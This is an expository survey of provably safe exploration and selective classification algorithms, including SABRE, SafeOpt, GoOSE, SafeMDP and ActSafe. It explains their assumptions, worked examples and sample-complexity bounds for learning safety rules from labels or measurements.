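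In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study hypotheses that can output a refusal instead of a label. Their example is a small device that classifies easy inputs itself and sends hard ones to an accurate model on a server. The device learns the true label only when it uses the server. The paper compares the learner with the rule that refuses least often among those in a finite class that make no mistakes on the data. Even this rule may refuse often. A rule that makes no mistakes always exists because the class includes one that always refuses.

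Gangrade and colleagues' learner doesn't assume realizability, so it can't guarantee that it will make no mistakes. It removes any rule it has seen make a mistake. When the remaining rules disagree, it refuses with a fixed probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the labels they propose. The random refusals catch bad rules that would otherwise go unnoticed. Over $T$ rounds, the learner refuses at most about $pT$ more times than the best rule, while its mistakes grow in proportion to $1/p$. It can therefore have about $T^{\mu}$ mistakes and $T^{1-\mu}$ extra refusals, for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and Gangrade and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on these rates. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and the size of the class, that might be 1,000 of each, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 extra refusals.

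### Paying for a label or predicting

When labels are random, even the true rule sometimes predicts wrongly, so agreement among hypotheses cannot rule out errors. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, limit the error rate instead. Patients arrive one at a time, and for each one the hospital either pays for a test that reveals whether the patient is sick, or predicts the result from features such as fever and blood oxygen. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of all patients so far who were predicted wrongly must stay below $\alpha$ throughout the run.

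SCOUT is designed for a logistic model, in which the probability of disease depends on a score, a weighted sum of the patient's features. If the weights and the patient population were known, the natural policy would be to test everyone whose score is close to zero, where disease is about as likely as not, and predict for the rest. SCOUT estimates both as it goes and widens the band of scores it tests to allow for uncertainty. With high probability, it tests whenever this informed policy would, and the number of extra tests grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with the error limit $\alpha$ at 5 and 10 percent, SCOUT's error rate began far below the limit and rose toward it without crossing it. The informed policy, which meets the limit only on average, often exceeded it.

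The $\sqrt{T}$ bound excludes the tests that even the informed policy needs, which are numerous in the model used by Baharav and colleagues. They assume that the weights and the features both have length at most one, so the score lies between $-1$ and $1$. Even at these extremes, a prediction is wrong with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27 percent. To keep the expected error rate at 5 percent, the hospital must test at least 81 percent of patients, however much it has learned.

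## Acting only where yes/no labels have settled what is safe

Unlike the learners in the prediction problems above, which are given their inputs, a robot has to travel to the situations it needs to learn about, and every step on the way must be safe. SABRE ("safe binary-feedback reinforcement learning"), the algorithm of Bennett and colleagues, applies the rule of unanimous agreement to this harder problem. The agent takes only certified actions and seeks out places where the surviving rules disagree, so that a person can label them.

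### What SABRE assumes

The agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps, and a safety rule $f$ labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. Bennett and colleagues assume that the true rule $f^*$ is in a known class $F$ (realizability) and that the agent has a fallback that is safe in every state. The fallback could be standing still, ending the episode early, or handing control to an expert.

The oracle supplies labels between episodes and makes no errors. It can label any action in a state the agent has observed, including actions the agent refused to take. It can't label actions in unseen states, because a state may be a camera image and nobody knows in advance which images the agent will encounter.

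SABRE also needs an ordinary reinforcement learner to optimize the policy. Given any reward function and any set of policies, this learner must find a nearly optimal policy in the set with high probability, while following only policies from the set. Bennett and colleagues show that a simple filter can usually keep a learner inside the set. The filter replaces each uncertified action with the fallback's action, so the learner interacts with an ordinary environment in which several actions have the same effect.

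### Exploring toward disagreement

Let $D$ be the labels collected so far and $V(D)$ the version space. For each rule $f$, let $\Pi_{\text{safe}}(f)$ contain the fallback and every policy whose actions $f$ always labels safe. The certified policies are those that every surviving rule accepts:

$$\Pi(D) = \bigcap_{f \in V(D)} \Pi_{\text{safe}}(f).$$

SABRE then proceeds as follows.

1. Compute $\Pi(D)$ and keep it fixed for one epoch.
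2. Give the learner an artificial reward of 1 for each step in a state where the surviving rules disagree about at least one action, and have it find a certified policy that collects as much of this reward as possible.
3. Run that policy for $m$ episodes, and ask the oracle to label every disputed action in the states observed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then start a new epoch with the enlarged $\Pi(D)$.
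5. After the last epoch, have the learner optimize the real reward within $\Pi(D)$.

Suppose the robot in the hallway starts each episode on tile 1 and can move forward, move back or stay. The owner has told it that tiles 1 to 3 are safe, and the staircase begins at tile 9. In the first epoch, the only disputed action within reach is moving forward from tile 3. The artificial reward draws the robot to tile 3, and the owner labels the move safe. In the second epoch, the robot can go to tile 4 and get a label for the next move. It continues to get one label per epoch until the sixth, when the owner labels moving forward from tile 8 unsafe and only the true rule is left. Three labels could have been enough if the robot had been free to ask about any tile.

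### Why safety is certain and success only probable

As with enumeration, correct labels never eliminate $f^*$, so $f^*$ accepts any policy that every surviving rule accepts. An unlucky run or a poor learner can only leave the set of certified policies small, and in the worst case the agent keeps following the fallback.

How much reward the agent earns depends on how much disagreement remains. Let $U(D)$ be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting a state with a disputed action during an episode. If the best safe policy is changed to switch to the fallback in such states, the new policy is certified and differs from the original only in episodes that reach one. Reward is at most 1 per step, so over $H$ steps the change lowers expected reward by at most $H\,U(D)$. With five steps per episode and a 1 percent chance of reaching a disputed state, the loss is at most 0.05.

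SABRE is designed to reduce $U(D)$ to $\epsilon/(2H)$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward. It can fail if the sampled episodes are unrepresentative or if the learner fails to find a good exploratory policy, and the theorem limits the total probability of these failures to $\delta$.

A further difficulty is that $U(D)$ covers all safe policies, including those that the agent cannot yet certify and therefore cannot run. Bennett and colleagues handle this with $H$ epochs. Every policy faces the same distribution of starting states, so the agent can settle nearly all disputes there in the first epoch. It can then copy the first action of almost any safe policy, which lets it explore the states that come second, and so on to the end of the episode.

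A simpler method would skip the artificial reward and have the agent pursue the real reward from the start, using the fallback and asking for labels in disputed states. This is just as safe, but Bennett and colleagues could not prove how fast it learns. Suppose tile 1 is the dirtiest of the certified tiles and tile 8 is dirtier. A robot that soon settles on tile 1 may never return to the end of the certified stretch, so the owner never labels the next move. The number of labels is also hard to bound, because the standard theory of active learning assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, and this agent may change its policy, and with it the distribution of states, in every episode. SABRE keeps each exploratory policy unchanged for $m$ episodes, so the theory applies to each batch.

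### Measuring how hard the safety rule is to learn

The bounds for SABRE depend partly on the *VC dimension* $d_{\text{VC}}$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For the hallway it is 1, because the rules can label any one tile safe or unsafe, but cannot label two tiles in every combination. For example, no rule labels tile 8 safe and tile 5 unsafe. A finite class has a VC dimension of at most $\log_2|F|$.

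The singletons of the previous section also have VC dimension 1, although a learner that must never be wrong may have to refuse on a million inputs. The *disagreement coefficient* $d_\theta$ measures this difference. Take all the rules that differ from the true one on at most a share $r$ of inputs, and find the share of inputs on which at least one of them is wrong. The coefficient is the largest possible ratio of that share to $r$. For a threshold on a line it is at most 2, since the nearly correct thresholds all lie close to the true one, on either side. For singletons on 20 bits, with all strings equally likely, any two rules differ on just two strings, yet on every string at least one rule is wrong, so the coefficient is $2^{20}/2$, or 524,288. The coefficient can also be infinite, and Bennett and colleagues have a more complicated version of their theorem for such cases.

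The *policy-cover dimension* $d_\Pi$, a property of the environment, is the smallest number of policies that in total visit every group of states at least as often as any single policy in a given set does. In an MDP with $S$ states it is at most $S$, because one can pick the policy that visits each state most. SABRE needs $d_\Pi$ to be bounded because a batch of labels reduces disagreement only where the current policy goes. Each batch at least halves the chance that its own policy meets a disputed state, until that chance is negligible. About $8d_\Pi$ batches are enough to halve the highest such chance among all policies in the set.

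### How many episodes and labels

Let $n(\epsilon,\delta)$ be the number of episodes the underlying learner needs without safety constraints, and let $A$ be the number of actions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE needs at most

$$\frac{H^4}{\epsilon}\, d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{\text{VC}} \log\frac{1}{\delta} \;+\; H\, d_\Pi\; n\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{H^2},\delta\right)$$

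episodes and, again with high probability,

$$A\,H^2\, d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{\text{VC}} \log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

labels. Labels are much cheaper than episodes when the accuracy requirement is strict. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the bound on labels but multiplies the bound on episodes by at least ten. This suits a setting in which the robot can practice all day but its owner has limited patience. The square of the disagreement coefficient appears in both bounds, however, so for singletons both are useless.

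For small finite MDPs, the underlying learner needs about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The bound for SABRE is $H^8S^2A/\epsilon^2$, multiplied by $d_\theta^2 d_{\text{VC}}$. Even without the class terms, this is $H^5S$ times as many. With $H=5$ and $S=21$, the ratio is 65,625. SABRE may call the learner about $HS = 105$ times, and each call must be $H^2 = 25$ times as accurate, which takes 625 times as many episodes. With four actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bounds are about 1 million episodes for the learner alone and 69 billion for SABRE. (The 2022 preprint had two more powers of $S$ in both bounds, which leaves the ratio the same.)

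Both figures are upper bounds, so 65,625 doesn't establish how much safety adds to the number of episodes needed. Nobody has shown that SABRE needs so many episodes, or that every safe learner does. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a better analysis might remove one of the two loops.

### An early experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial task with five steps, four actions and 21 hidden states, which the agent sees only through noisy observations. On one path the agent earns high reward but learns the safety rule slowly, while on another it gives up reward but learns the rule quickly. Unsafe actions lead to a third path, and the fallback leads to a safe path with no reward.

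In each of five runs, SABRE spent 5,500 episodes learning which actions were safe, 1,000 optimizing reward and 500 running the final policy. It took no unsafe actions. Its final return was close to the optimum of 2.8 and to the return of an unconstrained learner, which took many unsafe actions in its 7,000 episodes. The oracle labeled only about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs encountered.

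This is a proof of concept. The true safety rule was linear in the features the agent received, and the agent considered only linear rules, so the true rule was guaranteed to be among them (realizability). The learner, Proximal Policy Optimization, lacks the kind of performance guarantee the theorem requires. Still, 7,000 episodes were enough, which shows that the bounds can be extremely pessimistic.

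In a further comparison, the greedy method labeled data as often as SABRE and did almost as well overall, although SABRE learned the safety rule in fewer rounds of labeling. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether the greedy method has a guarantee of its own or fails badly on some tasks. For now, the proof supports exploring disagreement directly more strongly than the experiment does.

### Richer classes and more refusals

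When safety rules are assumed to be linear, SABRE checks an action by solving two linear programs, which find the lowest and highest safety scores the action could have under any linear rule consistent with the labels. If even the lowest score counts as safe, SABRE certifies the action. This is fast, but real safety rules are seldom linear in features specified in advance.

As in prediction, a richer class can mean more refusals, and some classes prevent the agent from certifying anything new. Bennett and colleagues give the example of rules built from a Gaussian kernel, which can fit any labeling of any finite set of inputs. However many labels the agent collects, some rule consistent with those labels still classifies the next unlabeled action as unsafe. Assuming a minimum gap between the scores of safe and unsafe actions makes learning possible again, but this extra assumption might be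 false. Bennett and colleagues also suggest training an ensemble of models and acting only where their outputs match. They caution that this may void the guarantee, since a few trained models can all give the same wrong answer even when some untrained rule in the class would give a different one.

### Planning with pessimistic preconditions

For some classes, a single rule can represent the whole version space. In classical planning, an *action model* lists each action's effects and its preconditions, which are the facts that must be true for the action to work. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) studies how to learn such models from demonstrations when every fact is observable, actions have deterministic effects, and each action's preconditions are a plain list of required facts.

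Suppose a robot has to learn when it can vacuum a rug. It sees one success, with the power on, the door closed, the lights on and no cord on the floor. Any of these conditions might be necessary, so the most pessimistic precondition includes all four. A second success with the door open shows that the door doesn't matter. The robot can now certify the action whenever the power and lights are on and no cord is on the floor. It still refuses when the lights are off, although they may be irrelevant too.

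The pessimistic precondition is the list of facts present in every success so far. A state that contains them all satisfies every consistent precondition. Aineto and Scala call the resulting model *sound* because its plans always work in the true model, although it rules out many others that would work. They also keep an optimistic, *complete* model, which contains a plan whenever the true model does. If the complete model has no plan for a task, the task is impossible. With enough demonstrations, both models converge to the true one.

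Learning is quick if the right demonstrations arrive. With 40 yes/no facts, the first success leaves a list of 40, and every later success that is informative about the precondition removes at least one. At most 41 successes can therefore change the list. But here too, the robot learns nothing about safety from its own certified actions. The list shrinks only when someone else shows the action working where the robot would have refused. Failures don't change the sound model, which already rules out the states in which they occur. They improve only the complete model. Aineto and Scala's method therefore needs demonstrations from an agent that acts in states the sound model rules out, whereas SABRE needs a person who can judge an action without seeing it carried out.

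### Learning about danger from a safe analogue

An agent can also gather evidence about a dangerous action by practicing a similar, harmless one. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, illustrate this with a tightrope walker who practices a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), needs no labels during training. The agent knows from the start which actions are immediately harmful, but not where its actions lead, so a step that seems harmless might make it lose its balance and later fall.

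The agent starts with a set of safe state-action pairs among which it can move freely. It also has an analogy function that matches the outcomes of one action with those of another and bounds how much their probabilities differ. For example, what it learns on a practice rope lets it bound the probabilities of outcomes on the real one. It certifies a new action only after establishing that it can return to the safe set without taking any harmful action.

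To do this, the agent must know every possible outcome of an action, including rare ones. Roderick and colleagues assume that each outcome is either impossible or has probability at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is known. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the chance that a possible outcome never appears in 100 trials is at most about 1 in 38,000. Because the agent can still miss an outcome, the guarantee is weaker than SABRE's "never". With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent takes no dangerous action, however long it runs, and makes only a polynomial number of clearly suboptimal moves.

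ASE also makes better use of the reward than SABRE does. It works out the best path under optimistic assumptions about unknown outcomes, then tries only actions that would help certify that path as safe. SABRE ignores the real reward while it explores, so it may spend many episodes settling the safety of places it will never need to visit. ASE's advantage shows up in Roderick and colleagues' experiments but not in their bound. On a grid of islands surrounded by danger and in a simple platform game, ASE made far fewer suboptimal moves than other safe methods, including a version of itself that expanded the safe set in every direction. None of the safe methods reached an unsafe state, while three unconstrained learners, which also used the analogies, reached between 83 and 5,016 on average.

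The weak point is the analogy, which someone has to supply. If the practice rope is indoors and the real one is exposed to wind, the agent may certify a step that makes it fall. Methods that use numeric safety measurements rely on a similar assumption, that nearby inputs are about equally safe. To reach the best safe policy, the agent also needs a close enough analogue for every step of the way back from each new action.

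### Doing without the fallback or the class

Later work has tried to relax SABRE's assumptions. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* objects to the assumption that the learner has a safe fallback in every state. Even a Formula One driver has no safe action left when the car is one meter from a brick wall at 100 kilometers an hour. If the oracle labeled the earlier acceleration unsafe, the car would never get there, but the person labeling would then have to foresee where each action leads.

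The paper's algorithm, LoBiSaRL, instead assumes a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, that limits how far the state can move in one step. The agent estimates a safety score for its next action and subtracts the most that the score could fall by the end of the episode if it followed the conservative policy from then on. It takes the action only if the result is above a threshold. The deduction grows with the number of steps remaining, so long episodes require a large safety margin at the start. In 100 random grid worlds, LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76 percent of an unconstrained agent's reward. An agent that checked only the current step earned 86 percent but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. LoBiSaRL's guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the true safety rule has the assumed statistical form.

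*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on a class of safety rules. Instead, several people judge whether each whole trajectory, such as a language model's response, is harmless enough. The paper assumes that a known function links the share of "yes" answers to the trajectory's underlying harmlessness score, so the yes/no labels give information about how harmless the trajectory is. The algorithm starts from a policy that meets every limit with some margin. It adds a penalty that grows without bound as the margin approaches zero and keeps each update small enough not to cross any limit.

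With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs satisfies the limits, including the slightly altered policies it uses to find a direction of improvement. In experiments on a synthetic task and a language model, the algorithm stayed within the limits throughout training. A standard method repeatedly broke them but came closer to the best reward. The limits apply to average harmlessness, so a permitted policy can still produce harmful responses.

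The guarantee also requires a great deal of feedback. For a policy with $d$ adjustable parameters, the bound on human judgments is about $\epsilon^{-8}+d^5\epsilon^{-7}$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 100 parameters, that is about $10^{17}$ judgments, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. SABRE's label bound grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, but it requires that the true rule be in the class and that the labels have no errors.

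*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) also avoids assuming a particular form for the safety rule. A person watches the robot and stops it when its trajectory becomes unsafe. Conformal prediction then uses these examples to calibrate a warning region that catches new unsafe trajectories at a chosen rate. This guarantee allows some misses and generally requires new cases to resemble the old ones statistically, which may not hold once the robot changes its behavior. The method also needs examples of trajectories that have already become unsafe.

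Another option is to replace the human labels with a proxy. The algorithm in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) treats an action as safe if it can plan a way to reverse it. If it can't verify a planned action, it stops and resets the training environment. As a filter during training, it outperformed other reversibility-based methods and came close to one with access to true safety labels. But reversibility is an imperfect proxy for safety. Vacuuming up dust is irreversible but harmless, and a robot that rolls under someone's feet may cause a fall even if it then rolls back.

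## Widening a known safe region step by step

SABRE depends on a person because the learner learns nothing new about safety from a yes/no label on an action it has already certified. A learner that can measure how safe an action is may not need a person, because it can use a Lipschitz constant to certify neighboring actions, as with the tilt readings in the sloping hallway. It can take measurements inside a small safe region, certify some points just outside it, and repeat from the enlarged region.

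*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that most later work of this kind builds on. One application in the paper is therapy for spinal cord injuries, where physicians choose stimulation patterns for implanted electrodes. Some patterns may hurt the patient, and nobody knows in advance which ones, but similar patterns tend to have similar effects. SafeOpt therefore starts from a pattern known to be safe and gradually extends to similar patterns that it can certify as safe. This is a bandit problem, so the learner may try any certified point next, whatever it tried before.

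### Certifying a point from its neighbor

Let $q(s)$ be the safety of a point $s$, and let $h$ be the limit below which a point is unsafe. The learner knows a Lipschitz constant $L$, so the safety of two points at distance $d(s,s')$ differs by at most $L\,d(s,s')$. It doesn't know $q(s')$ exactly, but its measurements give a lower confidence bound $\ell(s')$. It certifies a new point $s$ if some point $s'$ that it has already certified satisfies

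$$\ell(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

Even if safety falls as fast as $L$ allows from $s'$ to $s$, it is still at or above the limit at $s$.

Suppose that $q(s)=1-0.25s$, the limit is 0, and measurements have no noise. The safe region ends at $s=4$. The learner starts at $s=0$ and knows $L=0.5$ but not the formula for $q$. It measures a safety of 1 at the start. Safety can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, so the learner certifies everything up to $s=2$. There it measures 0.5 and certifies everything up to $s=3$, where it measures 0.25 and certifies everything up to $s=3.5$. Each measurement halves the distance between the certified region and the edge at $s=4$, so nine measurements reduce it to less than 0.01.

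### Why every certified point is safe

The proof is by induction. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give a short version. The points in the starting region are safe by assumption. Suppose that every point certified so far is safe, and that the learner now certifies $s$ from $s'$. Then

$$q(s)\ \ge\ q(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ \ge\ \ell(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ \ge\ h.$$

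The first inequality is the Lipschitz assumption. The second holds if the confidence bound at $s'$ is correct, and the third is the rule for certifying. The new point is therefore safe, and so is every point the learner certifies later.

Only the second inequality involves chance. If all the confidence bounds are correct in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$, then the learner avoids unsafe actions for the whole run with at least that probability, so the risk doesn't accumulate as the region grows.

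SafeOpt gets its confidence bounds from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Many curves are plausible at first, and each measurement makes curves that pass far from it less plausible. At every point, the distribution has a mean $\mu(s)$, which is the best guess, and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, which is small near measured points and large far away. The lower and upper bounds are $\mu(s)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$ and $\mu(s)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$. The designer chooses a function called the *kernel*, which determines how closely the values at neighboring points are related.

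The theorem requires $\beta$ to be large enough for the true function to stay inside the bounds everywhere. With the formula that Sui and colleagues use, $\delta=0.05$ and 100 measurements, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations to each side, even if the term for the complexity of the kernel is only 1. Later theorems allow narrower intervals, but experimenters often choose a fixed width instead. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause used three standard deviations, which they report is safe in practice and more efficient than the theoretical value. Their experiments therefore test a less cautious algorithm than the one in their theorem.

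### Choosing where to measure

In each round, SafeOpt considers the certified points that might have the highest reward and those that might enlarge the safe region, meaning that a reading as high as the upper bound would certify a new point. It measures whichever of these has the most uncertain value. In the basic version, one function measures both reward and safety, as when a therapy should help as much as possible and must never do worse than a set threshold. StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), first expands the safe region and then looks for the best point within it.

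Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt measures only safe points and eventually finds one whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best it could safely reach. Their bound on the number of measurements this takes grows at least in proportion to the number of reachable safe points and to $1/\epsilon^2$.

### What a wrong L does

If $L$ is too large, the learner remains safe but widens its safe region more slowly. In the worked example, each measurement multiplies the gap by $1-0.25/L$. With $L=2.5$, ten times the true rate of change, each measurement closes only a tenth of the remaining gap, and the learner needs 57 measurements instead of nine to get within 0.01 of the edge.

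If $L$ is too large, the learner may also never certify some safe points. SafeOpt chooses from a finite set of points, so suppose the learner can measure only at multiples of 0.1. To certify the next point, it needs a safety reading of at least $0.1L$ at the current one. With $L=0.5$ it stops at $s=3.9$, one point short of the edge. With $L=2.5$ it stops at $s=3.1$, and further measurements don't help.

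If $L$ is too small, the learner can leave the safe region. With $L=0.2$, it certifies everything up to $s=5$ after the first measurement, although the safe region ends at 4. The first inequality in the proof is then false, and the learner can't detect the error from the reading at $s=0$. If it tried $s=2$ next, it would find that safety had fallen by 0.25 per unit and could correct its $L$. But data can reveal such an error only where the learner has measured, so it still would not foresee a sudden drop farther on.

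Since $L$ is hard to estimate for an unknown function, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, suggested tuning robots without it. They certified a point if the Gaussian process's lower bound there was above the limit. Turchetta and colleagues did the same in their 2019 experiments. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also works directly from the Gaussian process, on the grounds that the usual methods require someone to choose an additional critical setting.

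This removes $L$ from the algorithm but still assumes a limit on how fast safety can change, now set by the kernel and a bound on the function's complexity. In the 2019 paper's theory, $L$ equals that bound when the kernel defines the distance between points. If the designer assumes too smooth a function, the intervals are too narrow and the learner can again certify unsafe points.

### Noise at the edge and safe islands

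When measurements are noisy, the last part of the expansion requires many more of them. Suppose each measurement in the worked example has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner uses an interval of two standard deviations. The average of $n$ measurements at one point is then accurate to about $0.2/\sqrt{n}$. At a distance of 1 from the edge, safety is 0.25, so one measurement is typically enough to show that safety is positive. At a distance of 0.1 it takes about 64 measurements, and at 0.01 about 6,400. Without noise, one measurement would be enough at any of these distances.

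Some safe points stay out of reach however many measurements the learner takes. A reading at $s'$ certifies everything within a distance of $(\ell(s')-h)/L$. On a line, a reading that certified a point beyond an unsafe stretch would also certify the unsafe stretch, so a correct certificate never extends past it. In two or more dimensions the learner may find a way around, unless unsafe points surround the region. If the best stimulation pattern lies beyond a band of painful ones, SafeOpt will not find it unless someone supplies a second safe starting point on the far side. Sui and colleagues point out that no safe algorithm with the same information could certify such points, so they compare SafeOpt only with the best reachable point. Noise shrinks the reachable region further by closing off passages where safety exceeds the limit by less than $\epsilon$.

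### Expanding only toward a goal

Many of the measurements near the edge may also be unnecessary. Suppose the highest reward in the worked example is at $s=1$. The first measurement, with $L=0.5$, already certifies that point. A learner that maps the whole safe region still takes the other eight measurements, and with noise it takes thousands. Turchetta and colleagues observed that StageOpt kept measuring near the edge after it had certified the best point.

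Their alternative, GoOSE ("goal-oriented safe exploration"), works with any existing optimizer, including one that ignores safety. The optimizer proposes a point from those that could still be safe. If GoOSE has certified the point, the optimizer may try it. Otherwise GoOSE picks uncertified points that look useful for reaching the proposal. It then measures the most uncertain of the certified points that could help certify them. It repeats this until it either certifies the proposal or shows that it can't do so to accuracy $\epsilon$, in which case the optimizer proposes another point.

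GoOSE's worst-case bound is no better than the bound for mapping everything, because the optimizer may propose points all along the edge. But in tests on randomly generated functions, GoOSE approached the best reward faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. Its advantage was greater in two dimensions than in one, because the edge in two dimensions contains more points that are irrelevant to the reward.

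### Being able to return

In an MDP, the learner has to travel to each point it wants to measure, and a safe place can be a trap. The hallway robot might roll down a ramp onto a level tile from which every exit is too steep. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this setting with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The learner knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It may enter a new state only if three conditions hold:

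- the state satisfies the certification rule;
- the learner can reach it in one step from the current region;
- a path leads from it back to that region through certified states.

The learner's way back may pass through states it has certified but not yet visited. SafeMDP picks the most uncertain state that could enlarge the safe region and takes the shortest safe path to it. With high probability it explores everything it can safely reach, up to accuracy $\epsilon$, without entering an unsafe state or getting stuck.

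Turchetta and colleagues later compared SafeMDP with GoOSE on elevation maps of Mars, where a simulated rover had to find a safe route to a target. The real rover they based the task on can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 to be cautious. Over 64 tasks, GoOSE needed on average 30 percent as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first route. Much of the reduction comes from using the goal to guide exploration, which SafeMDP cannot do.

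Both algorithms require a map of where actions lead. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues use neither a map nor a measure of safety. They call a state safe if the agent can get back from it to the starting region. Lipschitz constants limit how much the outcome changes when the state or the action changes slightly, so each move the agent has seen confines the outcome of a similar move to a ball, and several observations confine it to the intersection of their balls. The agent certifies an action only if every remaining possible outcome is in the safe region. Because the environment is deterministic, the guarantee has no failure probability, but it does require the constants to be large enough.

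Bıyık and colleagues tested the method only in one dimension, and they warn that the edge of the safe region grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. On a grid with ten cells per side, a square has 36 cells on its edge, and a six-dimensional cube has 737,856. The agent has to explore this edge because the method doesn't extrapolate from data.

### Certifying whole policies

For a robot that moves continuously, certifying states one at a time is often impractical. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) certifies policies instead. It starts with at least one safe policy and learns a model of how the robot moves. A policy is acceptable if its expected cost per episode stays below a limit under every model that is still plausible. During the expansion phase, ActSafe runs the acceptable policy whose path goes through the most uncertain parts of the model. This narrows down the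 plausible models, so more policies become acceptable. Later it pursues the real reward.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, though the actual cost of an episode can still exceed it. The bound on the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more.

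On two simulated balancing tasks with a Gaussian-process model, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the model's best estimate, ignoring its uncertainty, incurred some penalties but reached a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of a group of neural networks disagree. It violated the safety limits far less than earlier methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. But before these tests, each agent practiced for 200,000 steps in which unsafe actions weren't penalized, because randomly initialized networks can't predict what is dangerous. The theorem doesn't cover this practice period, during which a real robot would need supervision.

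*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent air. The learner starts with one control program known to be safe and runs each program it tries many times to estimate how often the system stays within bounds. These runs must begin from the same starting conditions, so the learner also certifies that the system will probably end up where someone can reset it. If its bounds on smoothness are too cautious, exploration is slower but still safe.

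The theorem requires an enormous amount of data. If the system is smooth enough and the uncertainty threshold is $\eta$, the learner tries up to about $\eta^{-3}$ programs, and for $N$ programs it needs about $N^3$ runs of each. With $\eta=0.1$, that is up to about 1,000 programs and a billion runs of each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Their experiment shows how much strict limits reduce what the learner finds out. The strictest setting required at least a 90 percent chance of being within bounds at each moment. After 1,000 rounds, the learner's mean squared error in predicting the safety of randomly chosen programs was 0.70, compared with 0.002 for a learner without limits. Most of the careful learner's error was on programs far from any it had tried. Brogat-Motte and colleagues also found that exploration can slow or stop at programs near the required probability, because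 certifying them takes especially accurate estimates.

### Faster calculations, slower expansion

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm by Murali and colleagues, replaces the Gaussian process with a local average. Each new measurement changes only the stored totals for nearby states, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has collected. The rules for certifying states and returning from them are essentially those of SafeMDP.

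On a grid of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds and entered no unsafe states, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe, against 674 for the other method. This comparison of safe states is doubtful because the grid they describe has only 1,600 cells, and because they let the other method stop expanding early, once its best policy led toward the interior of the safe region.

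The local average introduces an error of its own, because measurements from neighboring cells may differ from the true value by up to $L$ times the averaging distance. More data doesn't remove this error. In the experiments $L$ was 0.08 and the distance was one cell, so the confidence interval never became narrower than 0.08 on each side. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the theorem then allows a loss of at least 16 out of a maximum total of 100. The algorithm also needs more rounds of exploration than the competing algorithm. Murali and colleagues used the same $L$ for Mars as for a randomly generated grid, so the theorem applies to the Mars test only if the terrain changes that slowly.

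### Finding a safe dose

Drug trials also have to approach an unknown limit from below. In *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) consider a trial that must find the most effective of several drugs while giving patients only safe doses. Each drug has a known safe starting dose, and each test gives noisy readings of the benefit and the side effects. In the simplest version, the benefit and the side effects are both proportional to the dose. The algorithm gives the highest dose it has certified as safe, updates its estimate of the side effects, and raises the dose as far as the most pessimistic estimate allows. It drops a drug once another is clearly better at safe doses.

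Wang and colleagues also prove how many tests any such trial needs. Let $r_i$ be the benefit that drug $i$ gives per unit of side effects, and let $r_{\text{best}}$ be the same ratio for the best drug. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which the greatest safe benefit of drug $i$ falls short of the best drug's. If the noise has variance 1 and nothing but safety limits the dose, the expected number of tests is at least proportional to

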